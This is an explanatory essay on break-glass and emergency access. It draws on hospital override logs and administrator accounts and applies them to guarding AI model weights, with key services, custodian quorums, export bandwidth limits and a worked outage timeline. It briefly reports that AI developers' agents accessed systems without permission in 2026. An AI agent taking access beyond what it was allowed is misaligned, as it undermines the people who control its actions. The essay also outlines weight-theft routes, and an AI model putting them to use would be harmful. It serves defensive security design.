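Ferreira (2010), in *Modelling Access Control for Healthcare Information Systems*, studied what happened when Hospital São João in Porto, which had more than 1,300 beds, introduced an override for genetic reports. Its doctors had realised that any of them could open these reports, which Portuguese law reserved for a defined group. The hospital authorised 11 doctors and required everyone else to pass a warning and give a reason. The system logged each attempt and sent a weekly list to the clinical board.

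Between 13 May 2009 and 13 January 2010, 135 doctors outside the group went through with 562 overrides, or about 70 a month. That averages about four each, but a few doctors may have made most of them. In another 448 cases, the doctor stopped at the warning, choosing "no" in 44 and closing the browser in 404.

Ferreira takes the abandoned attempts as evidence that the warning stopped access that nobody would otherwise have prevented. About 44% of attempts ended at the warning, a large effect for one screen. However, the hospital had decided not to mark genetic reports in the list, so doctors couldn't tell which reports would trigger it. Some of the 448 abandoned attempts were probably accidental clicks by people who didn't want a genetic report. Others may have come from doctors who needed the report and gave up, and the log doesn't distinguish the two.

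Her before-and-after comparison is weaker. She compares those eight months with the same months a year earlier, when the hospital had no warning, and writes that access by unauthorised doctors fell from 25% to 14%. These percentages appear to be accesses divided by the number of genetic reports on file, not shares of all accesses. For example, 562 accesses divided by 3,979 reports is 14%. A doctor who opened the same report five times would count five times, so 14% isn't necessarily the share of reports that unauthorised doctors opened either.

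Her percentages can be turned back into approximate counts.

| | 2008–09, no warning | 2009–10, with warning |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic reports on file at the end | 1,909 | 3,979 |
| Attempts by doctors outside the group | About 477 | 1,010 |
| Attempts that succeeded | About 477 | 562 |
| Successes per report on file | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Successes per new report, estimated | 0.42 | 0.41 |

The number of unauthorised reads rose by about 18%, while the number of reports on file more than doubled, so reads per report on file fell. That comparison is fair only if doctors consult old reports as often as new ones. If they mostly read a report soon after it arrives, it is better to compare reads with new reports. The hospital had been tagging genetic reports since late November 2007, so about 141 arrived each month before the first period ended and about 173 each month in the following year. If reports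 arrived at a steady rate, the number of successful reads per new report hardly changed.

There is also evidence for Ferreira's reading. Attempts roughly doubled, in step with the reports on file, as one would expect if doctors kept consulting old reports. But attempts can also rise because a doctor who closes the warning and comes back an hour later is counted twice. The pilot therefore gives good evidence of how often people stop at a warning, but uncertain evidence that the warning reduced unauthorised reads.

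### Medicine cabinets

Hospital wards often keep drugs in an automated dispensing cabinet, which controls and records who takes what. An override lets a nurse take a drug before the pharmacist's usual check of the prescription. This is useful when a patient is having a seizure, but a nurse can also use it because the pharmacy is slow.

Jung, Walsh and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, reviewed 54 publications on these cabinets. According to one from 2023, frequent overrides in non-emergency situations put patients at risk and contribute to medication errors. The harm comes when well-meaning staff skip a check that would have caught a mistake. An administrator who uses an emergency account to save time takes a similar risk, because nobody else reviews the change before it takes effect.

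Hospitals should calculate the override rate for each ward, as a share of all doses taken from the cabinet. An emergency department may have a high rate for good reasons, but the same rate on a ward for planned operations would suggest a problem with the pharmacy. One hospital's rate is also a poor guide to another's. Jung and colleagues found that differences in setting, supply arrangements and technology limited how far they could generalise from the studies.

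### Why administrators may differ

All these figures are for people whose sign-in identifies them in the log, as Norway's access control guidance, *Fact sheet 14*, requires. People who use a shared emergency account may expect less scrutiny.

Other differences suggest that emergency administrator accounts are used less often than hospital overrides. A clinician can override access controls in a few seconds at their own screen, while opening a sealed credential requires a trip, two custodians and a logbook entry. Hospitals also have thousands of clinicians, whose patients move between departments every day, whereas a company may have six administrators and an identity provider that rarely fails. Override rates therefore probably overstate how often people open a well-sealed account. They are a better guide to an account whose password six engineers know by heart, because using it is nearly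 as easy as an override.

A low count is also less reassuring for administrators, because one session could be enough to copy every record.

There doesn't appear to be a reliable public count of how often organisations use sealed administrator accounts or sign in as the root user of a cloud account. No AI developer appears to publish a count either. The promotional case study on SAP Firefighter logs doesn't provide one, because it measures how fast the company cleared its logs, not how fast people created them.

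Asking companies whether they have an emergency account would not show how often staff use it, and managers asked about frequency may answer from memory or from policy. A useful survey would collect the number of emergency sign-ins in the last 12 months, how many of them were drills, and how many times normal access failed. An organisation can get these numbers from its own logs in an afternoon.

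### Why people keep coming back

Engineers return to the emergency account mainly because the normal way to get access is slow, because they have no tool for the job, or because using the account has no downside for them.

An engineer fixing a broken service at night will take whichever route to access is faster. If a request for temporary elevation usually takes 40 minutes and the custodians can open the safe in 15, she'll ring the custodians. She may feel sure that the manager who hasn't answered would have agreed. If nobody shortens the wait, the emergency account becomes the normal route at night, even though the organisation never decided that it should.

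Access rules that don't fit the work also make emergency access routine. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, explains that clinicians must be able to bypass strict rules because care is often too unpredictable to fit them. A patient may change diagnosis and department several times in a week, while the rules still reflect the first department. In a survey of 395 doctors, medical secretaries and radiographers that Hystad cites, 26.5% said that missing access rights had prevented them from doing tasks. People in that position are likely to use any override they have. Administrators have the same problem when a server moves to another team but its access list isn't updated.

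In 146 of the overrides in the Porto log, 26% of the total, the doctor chose the reason that they should belong to the authorised group. In another 19, the doctor wrote that they already did. Some of these doctors were surely wrong, but the list of 11 doctors may have been too short or out of date, and anyone wrongly left off would have to override the warning every time.

When the emergency route is also the quick one, inconvenience to the user is the only thing that makes a person hesitate, and the hospital email trial suggests that even mild inconvenience can be enough. For an administrator, it might be a call from the duty officer or ten minutes at a review meeting. If neither follows the first unnecessary use, the administrator and the colleagues who watched learn that the account is available for routine work.

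Each unnecessary use makes the next one easier. The duty officer gets used to the alarm, custodians stop asking questions, and engineers know how to open the safe better than they know how to request temporary elevation. People also stop complaining about the slow normal route because they no longer use it.

### Turning repeated uses into tools

Rostad and Edsberg considered the log too large to audit, but found that the informative reasons staff had given were a starting point for working out how to meet the same needs without an override. They expected more structured and detailed logging to make this easier. The Porto reasons can be read in the same way.

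| Reason given in Porto | Overrides | What the hospital could change |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent, though not normally allowed | 232 | Ask for something more specific |
| Should belong to the authorised group | 146 | Review who belongs |
| Already belongs to the group | 19 | Correct the list, or explain it to the doctor |
| Is one of the patient's doctors, or is following up the patient's problem | 87 | Consider limited access while treating the patient |
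| Requested the test | 30 | Send the result to whoever requested it |
| Pregnancy, infertility, blood clotting or another specialist question | 48 | Consider adding those specialists |

Urgent cases make up 41% of the total and are the only ones that don't suggest a change the hospital could make. A doctor in a hurry can truthfully choose that reason every time, which is why Ferreira wanted it to be more detailed. The law limits some of the changes suggested by the other cases, since the hospital can't open genetic reports to every doctor who would find them convenient. The 30 overrides by doctors who said they had requested the test are odd, because the hospital's new rules allowed only members of the authorised group to request one. The doctors may have ordered those tests before the rules took effect, or the rules may not have worked. Either possibility would be worth following up.

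Twelve of the 26 uses in the software company's log were to restart the payment queue, so the company should write a command that only restarts the queue and let on-call engineers run it under their own names. Removing those uses would raise the share that happened during a real lock-out from 23% to 43%. If the company also finds a second approver for night-time requests, it can remove the five uses where a request went unanswered. Six of the remaining nine uses, or 67%, were during lock-outs, and somebody should then ask about the other three, which were marked "urgent".

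A simple rule would be to appoint someone to remove the cause whenever emergency access is used twice in a year for the same reason. She might write a command, correct an access list or change an approval rule. If she decides that none of these is worth the effort, she should record that decision so that a third use doesn't come as a surprise. A new command can be too broad. One that runs any script on the payment server, for example, would reduce the number of emergency uses without reducing the risk, and it would be less carefully guarded than the safe.

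### Making normal access fast enough

The organisation should time both the normal approval route and the emergency route at night, from the first request to the first command. If the emergency route is faster, the organisation can speed up approvals by naming more approvers, paying one to be on call, or letting low-risk requests through automatically under the engineer's own name. Making the safe harder to open is another option, but it would slow the response to a real lock-out.

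Norwegian hospitals have tried to anticipate requests for access. In an example Hystad takes from the national standard for patient records, a surgeon decides that a patient should have a check-up a year after an operation, and records the decision and the information the check-up will need. A year later, a different doctor opens the record, states that he is carrying out the planned check-up, and gets access to that information. He doesn't need an override because the surgeon's decision already covers his work, and the log links his access to that decision. A company could do the same for planned maintenance. Once a manager approves the work, the assigned engineer would get the necessary rights only for the evening of the work.

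Plans work well for foreseeable tasks, but they can't cover a new kind of fault. As the plans become more complete, any remaining use of the emergency account is more likely to be either a real emergency or misuse.

Fixing access rules can take much longer than writing software. In Porto, the warning screen was first used four years and four months after the genetics law was published, though design and programming took only two months. The longest delay, two years and five months, came after the request went to the hospital's ethics commission, and Ferreira could not establish what happened during that time. An organisation that waits for perfect access rules will rely on its emergency account for years, so it should write the narrow commands first.

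### When a low count is misleading

Engineers who find the emergency account troublesome to use might instead keep an administrator session open for weeks, share a colleague's personal account, or create an extra account, such as svc-backup2, for next time. Each of these workarounds would lower the count of emergency account uses while making the organisation less safe, so a manager who rewards teams for a low count may encourage them.

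Sørlandet Hospital in Norway began basing access on treatment decisions in 2012, and staff complained that they had to use overrides too often. Partly for that reason and partly for patient safety, the hospital gave them wider access than it had originally wanted. Hystad doesn't say how much the number of overrides then fell, but wider access removes the need for an override without making anyone's access more justified. The Norwegian health inspectorate had already criticised hospitals in 2008 for granting wide access to avoid overrides.

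Access controls and logging can also keep people from doing their work. Hystad cites a survey in which 37% of 206 hospital staff said they had put off work because of access controls, and 25% said they had not looked at the patient's record before providing care. The survey results don't show why, though slow sign-in may have been one cause. In other surveys, 5.1% of one group and 14.7% of another said that thinking about the log had kept them from reading something they should have read. Similarly, an administrator who fears a difficult review might leave a fault until morning.

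These findings come from questionnaires, so the percentages depend on what people were willing to admit, but a count of overrides would have missed everything they reported. The findings also complicate the advice to hold users accountable for each use of the account. The reviewer's call should be quick and friendly when the use was justified, to discourage unnecessary uses without frightening people away from necessary ones.

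An organisation can check a low count of emergency account uses by comparing it with the number of times normal sign-in failed. Suppose sign-in failed three times last year and nobody used the emergency account. Perhaps each failure was short and nobody needed administrator rights. But if somebody changed a setting during one of them, the organisation should find out which account they used, because they may have relied on a workaround that the emergency account's log would not show.

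If the software company's emergency uses fall from 26 to nine, it should also see more uses of the new queue command and quicker answers to requests for elevation. If it sees more permanent administrators instead, the engineers have probably found another shortcut. The company can also look for administrator sessions that last longer than a shift, and survey engineers anonymously about how they got in the last time the normal route failed.

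## Emergency access to model-weight storage

A software company that uses its emergency account too often can usually repair any damage, but if someone copies an AI developer's model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, they can run the model and nobody can get the copy back. Weights are at least easier to guard than most secrets, because a developer can gather and secure them in one place. RAND, an American research institute, contrasts them with the techniques behind AI progress, which exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

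### The argument for a way in

The case for an emergency route to the weights has three steps:

1. The weights must stay available, because the developer's products and research depend on them.
2. An outage can disable the system that normally authorises access to them.
3. Therefore somebody must be able to bypass that system and reach the weights.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) lists availability as a security objective alongside confidentiality and integrity. The draft comes from a non-profit task force that includes security engineers from AI laboratories, and it aims to protect leading AI systems against the most capable state attackers.

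Google Cloud's outage on 12 June 2025 supports the second premise. According to ThousandEyes' *Google Cloud Outage Analysis* (2025), an invalid automated update made it harder for Google to authorise requests, and services that relied on Google Cloud couldn't get authorisation.

The conclusion is stronger than these premises support. In the first step, weights are "available" if servers can load them and answer requests, but in the third step, "reaching" them means that a person opens them. The premises show only that somebody must be able to get the servers working while authorisation is down. Whether that person also has to read the weights depends on what has gone wrong.

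### Four needs in an emergency

Staff may have to repair authorisation, restart the service, restore a lost copy of the weights, or cut off access during a theft.

Engineers repair authorisation by correcting its rules or software. In June 2025, Google's engineers repaired theirs by switching off the faulty code. TechRadar's *We know what caused the recent massive Google Cloud outage* (2025) quotes Google's report that they identified the cause within ten minutes, had the switch ready after about 25, and finished rolling it out within 40. The new code had gone out without a feature flag, a setting that turns a feature off, so the switch had to act on a larger part of the system.

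Restoring a service can take much longer than finding the fault. During OpenAI's outage in December 2024, engineers identified the cause at 3:16 pm, three minutes after the first alert, but the first cluster didn't recover until 4:36 pm because they couldn't get into the overloaded control plane. OpenAI's *API, ChatGPT & Sora Facing Issues* (2024) describes how engineers worked in parallel to make clusters smaller, block network access to the administrative interface, and give that interface more capacity. None of these steps requires opening a weights file.

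The servers still have to read the weights when they start, but a developer can arrange this without giving any person the key. The storage holds only encrypted weights. A key service, running on hardware security modules like those that protect the internet's root key, checks a server before giving it the decryption key. Thiergart and colleagues want a design in which the AI chip receives the weights encrypted and decrypts them internally. The chip would also encrypt anything it passes back to the server, so the server's administrator would see only encrypted data.

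An engineer can restore a lost copy while it is still encrypted:

1. She finds an intact encrypted copy and moves it to the new storage.
2. A program computes the copy's hash and compares it with the hash somebody recorded when they made the backup.
3. A server obtains the key from the key service and loads the weights.

If the hashes match, the copy is identical to the backup. The engineer never handles the key. She could still restore an old version by mistake or on purpose, so the list of hashes should show which version is current, and she shouldn't be able to edit the list.

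Restoring the weights from another site can be slow. Thiergart and colleagues put the weights in "Weight Enclaves", isolated networks that each occupy a single site. They forbid direct network links between enclaves, and large transfers have to travel on encrypted disks. A developer that wants to recover within minutes therefore needs a spare encrypted copy at the same site as well as one elsewhere.

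To cut off a thief, a responder needs only the power to close the network link out of the enclave and to stop the key service from releasing more keys. She needs both powers because a server that has already loaded the weights doesn't need the key again. Investigators can later use the logs and the volume of traffic to work out what left the enclave.

If a model starts to produce nonsense after an outage, an engineer can compare hashes to check whether the weight file has changed, and run a fixed set of test questions to check whether the model still works. She does not need to read the weights themselves, because she would learn very little from hundreds of billions of numbers.

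Recovery is harder if every hardware module that holds the key fails, because the encrypted copies are then useless until somebody loads the key into a new module from shares that custodians hold. Anyone who assembled the key outside the module could decrypt any copy they had. People therefore have to handle shares that could together unlock the weights, even though nobody needs to read the weights themselves.

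### Keeping the repairer away from the keys

An engineer who controls the authorisation system could add herself to the list of people allowed to read the weights, copy the file, and remove her name before anyone checked. Restricting an emergency account to repairing that system therefore doesn't protect the weights if the key service relies on the system to decide who gets keys.

The emergency account must not be able to get the key released, and giving the key service its own administrators isn't enough to ensure this. If the key service still relies on the authorisation system to identify requesters, the engineer using the account can give her own program the identity of the service that runs the model, and the key service will release the key to it.

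Instead, the key service can check the machine directly. Thiergart and colleagues require AI chips to support attestation, in which a chip signs a description of the software it started with, using a secret the manufacturer built into it. The key service compares this description with its short list of approved software, without relying on the authorisation system. The engineer could try to change the approved software, so her account must also be unable to sign software.

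This separation isn't complete on current hardware. Thiergart and colleagues report that memory protection on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depends on the server's main processor, and that commercial chips' protections don't cover physical attacks. They also warn that current systems can't stop somebody from combining separately approved operations into a sequence that leaks data. An engineer with full control of the servers might therefore get at the weights without receiving the key. The emergency account should control as few of those servers as possible, and it must not be able to change the limit on outbound traffic.

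The key service also needs its own way to authenticate the custodians, such as hardware keys registered directly with it. If it relied on the identity provider, it would have the same circular dependency that HashiCorp's 2026 change introduced into Vault.

Bistolfi and colleagues propose an emergency account that can only request rights from approvers. This design suits the weights better than it suits a general outage, because if nobody can approve the release of a key, the weights stay encrypted and the repair of everything else can continue.

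### The case for no bypass

Apple has removed emergency access from some of its AI servers. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a service, announced in 2024, that handles requests too demanding for an iPhone or a Mac. The service's rules forbid any privileged interface that would let staff bypass its privacy guarantees, "even when working to resolve an outage or other severe incident".

Apple says that limits on a break-glass interface are very hard to enforce while somebody is using it, even if its access controls are well designed. For example, an administrator backing up a live server during an outage could accidentally copy users' data. It also says that criminals try to steal administrators' credentials so they can use these interfaces.

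Apple's engineers therefore left out remote command lines and debugging tools. The servers have no general-purpose logging, and only measurements that Apple has specified and audited in advance can leave them. Each server runs only software that Apple has signed for it, and nobody can add more while it is running. If a fault doesn't show up in the permitted measurements, engineers would presumably have to reproduce it on another machine or issue new software.

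Apple controls software signing, so it could create a bypass by issuing a new release. To deter this, Apple records a fingerprint of every release in a public log, and users' devices refuse to send data to a server running unlogged software. Apple promises to publish the software within 90 days. A release with a hidden way in would therefore leave a permanent log entry, though outsiders might not be able to examine the software for some weeks.

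Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute*, published in June 2026, keeps the ban on privileged access in place for servers in Google Cloud data centres. Keys there are held in a separate protected virtual machine that receives no outside input. Hardware from at least two independent suppliers must attest to the software of any component that an attacker could use to steal user data. Apple was still phasing in the full set of protections that summer.

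However, Private Cloud Compute protects users' requests, which the service doesn't need after answering them. Apple's servers change the encryption keys for their data storage at every restart, which makes anything written earlier unreadable. Engineers can therefore wipe a faulty server without losing anything they need, but the master copy of a model's weights has to survive for as long as the developer wants to keep the model.

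Apple's position therefore works well for the servers that run a model, because each holds only a working copy that it can reload. An AI developer could reasonably have no emergency login to those machines. The position is much harder to defend for the key to the master copy, because a single fault could destroy the model if there were no bypass.

### The case for a quorum

Google lets an engineer act alone on its most critical services only during a lockout. Its description covers production systems in general, so a developer has to decide how far to extend that exception to model weights. An engineer working alone at a command line can repair an authorisation server, but could use the same kind of access to copy weights from a machine that holds them decrypted. The developer can keep the exception for authorisation servers and refuse it for machines that hold decrypted weights.

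Google's other controls are easier to apply to model-weight storage. For example, temporary membership of a powerful group typically lasts less than a day. Barrett and colleagues also sort data by how much harm improper access could cause. In their example, nobody has permanent access to highly sensitive data, and both reading and changing it count as high risk.

Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise critical operations on weights, at least one of them a custodian with the highest of five internal clearance levels. They would also require two authorised people to be present whenever anyone is inside the secure area, and a cleared person to escort visitors. They recommend pairs because a private company can't vet its staff as thoroughly as a government can.

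A developer choosing between a custodian quorum and no bypass has to weigh the risk of losing its model against the risk of custodians helping a thief. Suppose it has a 0.1% chance each year of losing every copy of the key, and retraining would cost $200 million. Without recovery shares, it would lose an average of $200,000 a year. Suppose also that theft of the model would cost it $10 billion, and that any three of five custodians can rebuild the key.

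| Custodians | Chance of a corrupt quorum | Average yearly loss from theft |
|---|---|---|
| Independent, each with a 1% chance of being corrupt | 0.001% | $100,000 |
| Three report to a manager who can direct them | At least 1% | At least $100 million |

If the chance of a corrupt quorum is treated as yearly, these invented figures show that the shares are worth having when the custodians are independent, but do far more harm than good otherwise. The table overstates the risk somewhat, because a corrupt quorum would also need a copy of the encrypted weights. But a developer that counts only its own losses understates the harm, since a dangerous model in the wrong hands would also hurt people outside the company.

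It is probably best to give nobody a way to read the weights, and to let a quorum of key custodians load the decryption key into replacement hardware. Keeping working hardware security modules at two sites would mean this is rarely needed. The custodians should enter their shares of the key directly into the new module, so that nobody sees the complete key.

### What the published standards cover

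*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, set out five security levels for protecting weights. The SL5 standard is named after the highest, Security Level 5. It is meant to protect against attackers comparable to 1,000 experts working for years with up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure.

The draft by Thiergart and colleagues has no control for emergency access. It covers only measures that take years to prepare, such as buildings and chips. They intend later versions to build on existing government baselines, so a later version may add one. They reproduce NIST's comment that organisations should consider the risks of requiring two people to approve an action when public and environmental safety requires an immediate response, but they don't work out how this applies to model weights.

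Under the draft, nobody may write and run code interactively inside a Weight Enclave, and all code must be tested and signed before it goes in. An engineer therefore couldn't improvise a repair there during an emergency. The draft doesn't include a faster procedure for urgent fixes, so the developer needs to prepare and sign likely repairs in advance.

The secure area can't contain wireless devices, cameras or microphones. A custodian there couldn't answer a mobile phone, so the developer would need a safe and a duty officer outside the area. Nobody could film the screen while logging was down, so the witness would have to rely on paper.

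Some protections could cause outages. Data travelling between sites must pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers, in sequence. A device that fails blocks traffic, which is safer than sending it unencrypted but means that one failure can cut the connection. If two devices each work 99.9% of the time and fail independently, both work about 99.8% of the time. Thiergart and colleagues list the design of backups for these devices as an open question.

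RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes purpose-built sites that use data diodes, which let data travel in only one direction. RAND acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access make such sites unsuitable for general use. Fixed software is likely to be easy to restart from a known copy but hard to repair if that copy contains the fault. RAND recommends the sites for "emergency response", meaning that the AI would be used in emergencies, not that staff would have emergency access to the sites.

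NIST is developing additions to its security catalogue that will cover model weights, in a project it recently renamed Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems. Auditors can't yet use the additions to determine who may open a weight store during an outage.

### How much can leave in an hour

Model weights are far larger than the text a model normally sends out, so a limit on outgoing bandwidth can slow theft while still letting the service run. Thiergart and colleagues want hardware to enforce the limit, so that it holds even if an attacker controls the software and nobody notices. They leave the exact limit to each organisation because it depends on the size of the model and the threat.

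Suppose a model has 500 billion weights and stores each in two bytes. It occupies 1 terabyte (TB), which is 8 × 10¹² bits. A limit of 100 megabits per second lets out 10⁸ bits each second, so copying the whole model takes:

8 × 10¹² ÷ 10⁸ = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours.

At 100 megabits per second, a one-hour emergency session could transfer at most 45 gigabytes (GB), or 4.5% of the 1,000 GB model.

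| Limit on outbound traffic | Time to copy 1 TB | Share copied in one hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes | All of it |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 45% |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 4.5% |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 0.45% |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 0.045% |

The bandwidth limit gives staff time to react. Google needed up to 40 minutes to roll out its switch in June 2025, which was quick for a problem of that size. In 40 minutes, a thief could take 3% of the model at 100 megabits per second. At 10 gigabits per second, the thief would have the whole model before Google's switch was ready.

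Limiting transfer speed alone won't stop a thief from taking the whole model in 23 one-hour sessions. The developer should also track the total data that leaves over weeks and investigate any that customers' requests don't explain. A thief might hide data in the model's ordinary answers, where it is harder to count.

A thief could also steal the model faster by first storing its weights at lower precision, which engineers often do to run a model on cheaper hardware, usually with some loss of quality. At four bits per weight, the same model takes up 250 GB, and a thief could copy it out in 5.6 hours, including 18% in the first hour. Reducing the precision inside the enclave requires a program that the developer has approved, which is another reason not to let the emergency account sign programs.

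The limit must also leave enough bandwidth for the service. A 100-megabit-per-second link can carry about 12.5 million characters of plain text a second, which is plenty for many text services but too little for one that generates a lot of video. Thiergart and colleagues suggest processing results inside the enclave and sending out only what users need, for example by removing a model's intermediate reasoning from its answers. They acknowledge that the method fails unless the model is much larger than its output.

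None of this stops somebody from walking out with a disk. The building rules that Thiergart and colleagues adopt require guards to respond to an alarm within five minutes if sensitive material is out in the open and within 15 if it is in approved containers. Encryption protects a stolen disk as long as the thief can't get the key.

### A design for one developer

A hypothetical AI developer keeps three encrypted copies of its model weights: a master and a spare at its main site, and another copy in a second city. Each city has a key service. Any three of five custodians can together rebuild the key. No custodian reports to another, and no two share a manager.

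| Action | Who can do it | What it doesn't permit |
|---|---|---|
| Stop key release or close the outbound link | Any one person on call | Reopening either |
| Repair authorisation and restart servers | One engineer, after two custodians release the emergency account's key, with a witness | Changing the key service, software signing, the export limit or the log store |
| Restore an encrypted copy | The same engineer | Decrypting it |
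| Reopen key release or the link | Three of the five custodians | Raising the export limit |
| Load the key into a new module | Three of the five custodians in person | Seeing the whole key |
| Read the weights directly | Nobody | |

One person can shut off access because a mistaken shutdown causes some downtime, whereas a delay during a theft could allow the whole model to be stolen. Opening access requires several people because the harm from a mistake may be permanent. An insider could still shut off access to interrupt the service, or to create a crisis that pressures custodians into approving a request. The log should therefore record who shut off access, and custodians should ask why before they reopen it.

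The off switch must never erase the key. Thiergart and colleagues allow a chip to erase its secrets when someone tampers with it, which is sensible for a chip that holds a working copy. But if the off switch erased the secrets in the key service, a false alarm could cause the loss of the model.

The key service logs each key release in the same building before it gives a server the key, and copies the log to an outside store. If it can't write the entry, it doesn't release the key, and the device in Ryan's accountable decryption protocol works the same way. Servers that already hold the weights keep running. If only the copying to the outside store stops, the key service raises an alarm and still lets servers restart, but custodians can't load the key into a new module until the copying resumes.

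The list of approved software can also lock the developer out. If engineers update every server at once and forget to add the new version to the list, the key service will refuse requests from all the servers. Keeping the previous version on the list lets engineers roll back without asking anyone to relax the rules. An old version with a known security flaw should come off the list, so the developer needs two versions without known flaws at all times.

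AI agents must not be able to read the credentials for any of these actions, because AI developers' own agents accessed systems without permission in 2026.

### One outage, minute by minute

One night a faulty rule reaches the developer's authorisation service. Rennick is the engineer on call, Tolland is the security duty officer, and Ashdown, Varley and Lund are custodians. The export limit is 100 megabits per second, and the model takes up 1 TB.

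| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 02:00 | The rule makes the service refuse every request. Customers get errors, and the engineers' usual repair tools stop working |
| 02:04 | A monitor at another provider rings Rennick and Tolland |
| 02:12 | Rennick finds the rule but can't withdraw it, because the tool for doing so needs authorisation too |
| 02:28 | Ashdown and Varley check the incident and release the emergency account's key. Tolland starts a timer |
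| 02:33 | Rennick signs in while Ashdown watches. The outside log store records the session |
| 02:41 | Rennick withdraws the rule. Servers that had crashed restart, and the key service checks each one before releasing the key |
| 02:47 | One storage unit has lost its copy of the weights. Rennick starts copying the encrypted spare over the internal network |
| 02:52 | Outbound traffic, normally a tenth of the limit, reaches the limit and stays there |
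| 02:55 | Tolland closes the outbound link alone. Customers lose the service again |
| 03:02 | The copy finishes and its hash matches. A research manager asks to open the file to be sure, but no account allows it |
| 03:06 | The logs show that the restarted servers were sending out crash reports |
| 03:10 | Rennick switches the servers to a signed configuration that keeps crash reports inside the enclave |
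| 03:15 | Rennick asks Tolland to reopen the link, which she can't do alone |
| 03:31 | Ashdown, Varley and Lund hear the explanation and reopen it with their own keys |
| 03:40 | The service is stable. Rennick signs out and returns the key |

Tolland was right to close the link even though nobody was stealing anything. A crash report can contain whatever was in a server's memory, including pieces of the weights if the hardware doesn't keep them encrypted there. In the three minutes at the limit, up to 2.25 GB left the enclave, or about 0.2% of the model. If she had waited for an explanation at 03:06, up to 10.5 GB would have left. The developer still has to find the reports that left and delete them.

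Her decision delayed customers by 36 minutes. Sixteen of those passed between Rennick's request and the third custodian's approval, and the developer could shorten that wait by calling Lund as soon as the emergency account came out of the safe. Letting Tolland reopen the link herself would be quicker, but then anyone who deceived or threatened her could get it reopened.

If Rennick had been a thief, the limit would have let him take at most 23 GB, about 2.3% of the model. His session lasted 67 minutes, but the link was open for only 31 of them. Without the key, any copy he took from storage would also have been encrypted.

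A real outage can last longer, as when OpenAI's services took 4 hours and 22 minutes to recover fully after customers first noticed the fault. An emergency session open that long could move nearly 20% of a 1 TB model at the same limit. The developer should therefore set an alarm on the total data transferred out during a session and require custodians to renew any session that runs past an hour.

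OpenAI's recovery also slowed because many services tried to download what they needed at once, which used up the available capacity and required manual work. Loading weights could cause the same congestion. If 1,000 servers each fetch 1 TB over an internal network that carries 1 terabit per second in total, they need about 2 hours and 13 minutes. To avoid that wait next time, engineers may be tempted to leave decrypted copies on the servers' disks, which would defeat the purpose of the key service. Restarting servers in groups would bring some customers back sooner, and servers could keep encrypted copies on their disks and fetch only the key.

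The developer can test this arrangement by switching off authorisation in a copy of the system that holds a worthless model of the same size. One engineer tries to restore the service with the emergency account, and another tries to read the weights with it. The drill succeeds only if the first engineer restores the service and the second cannot read the weights.
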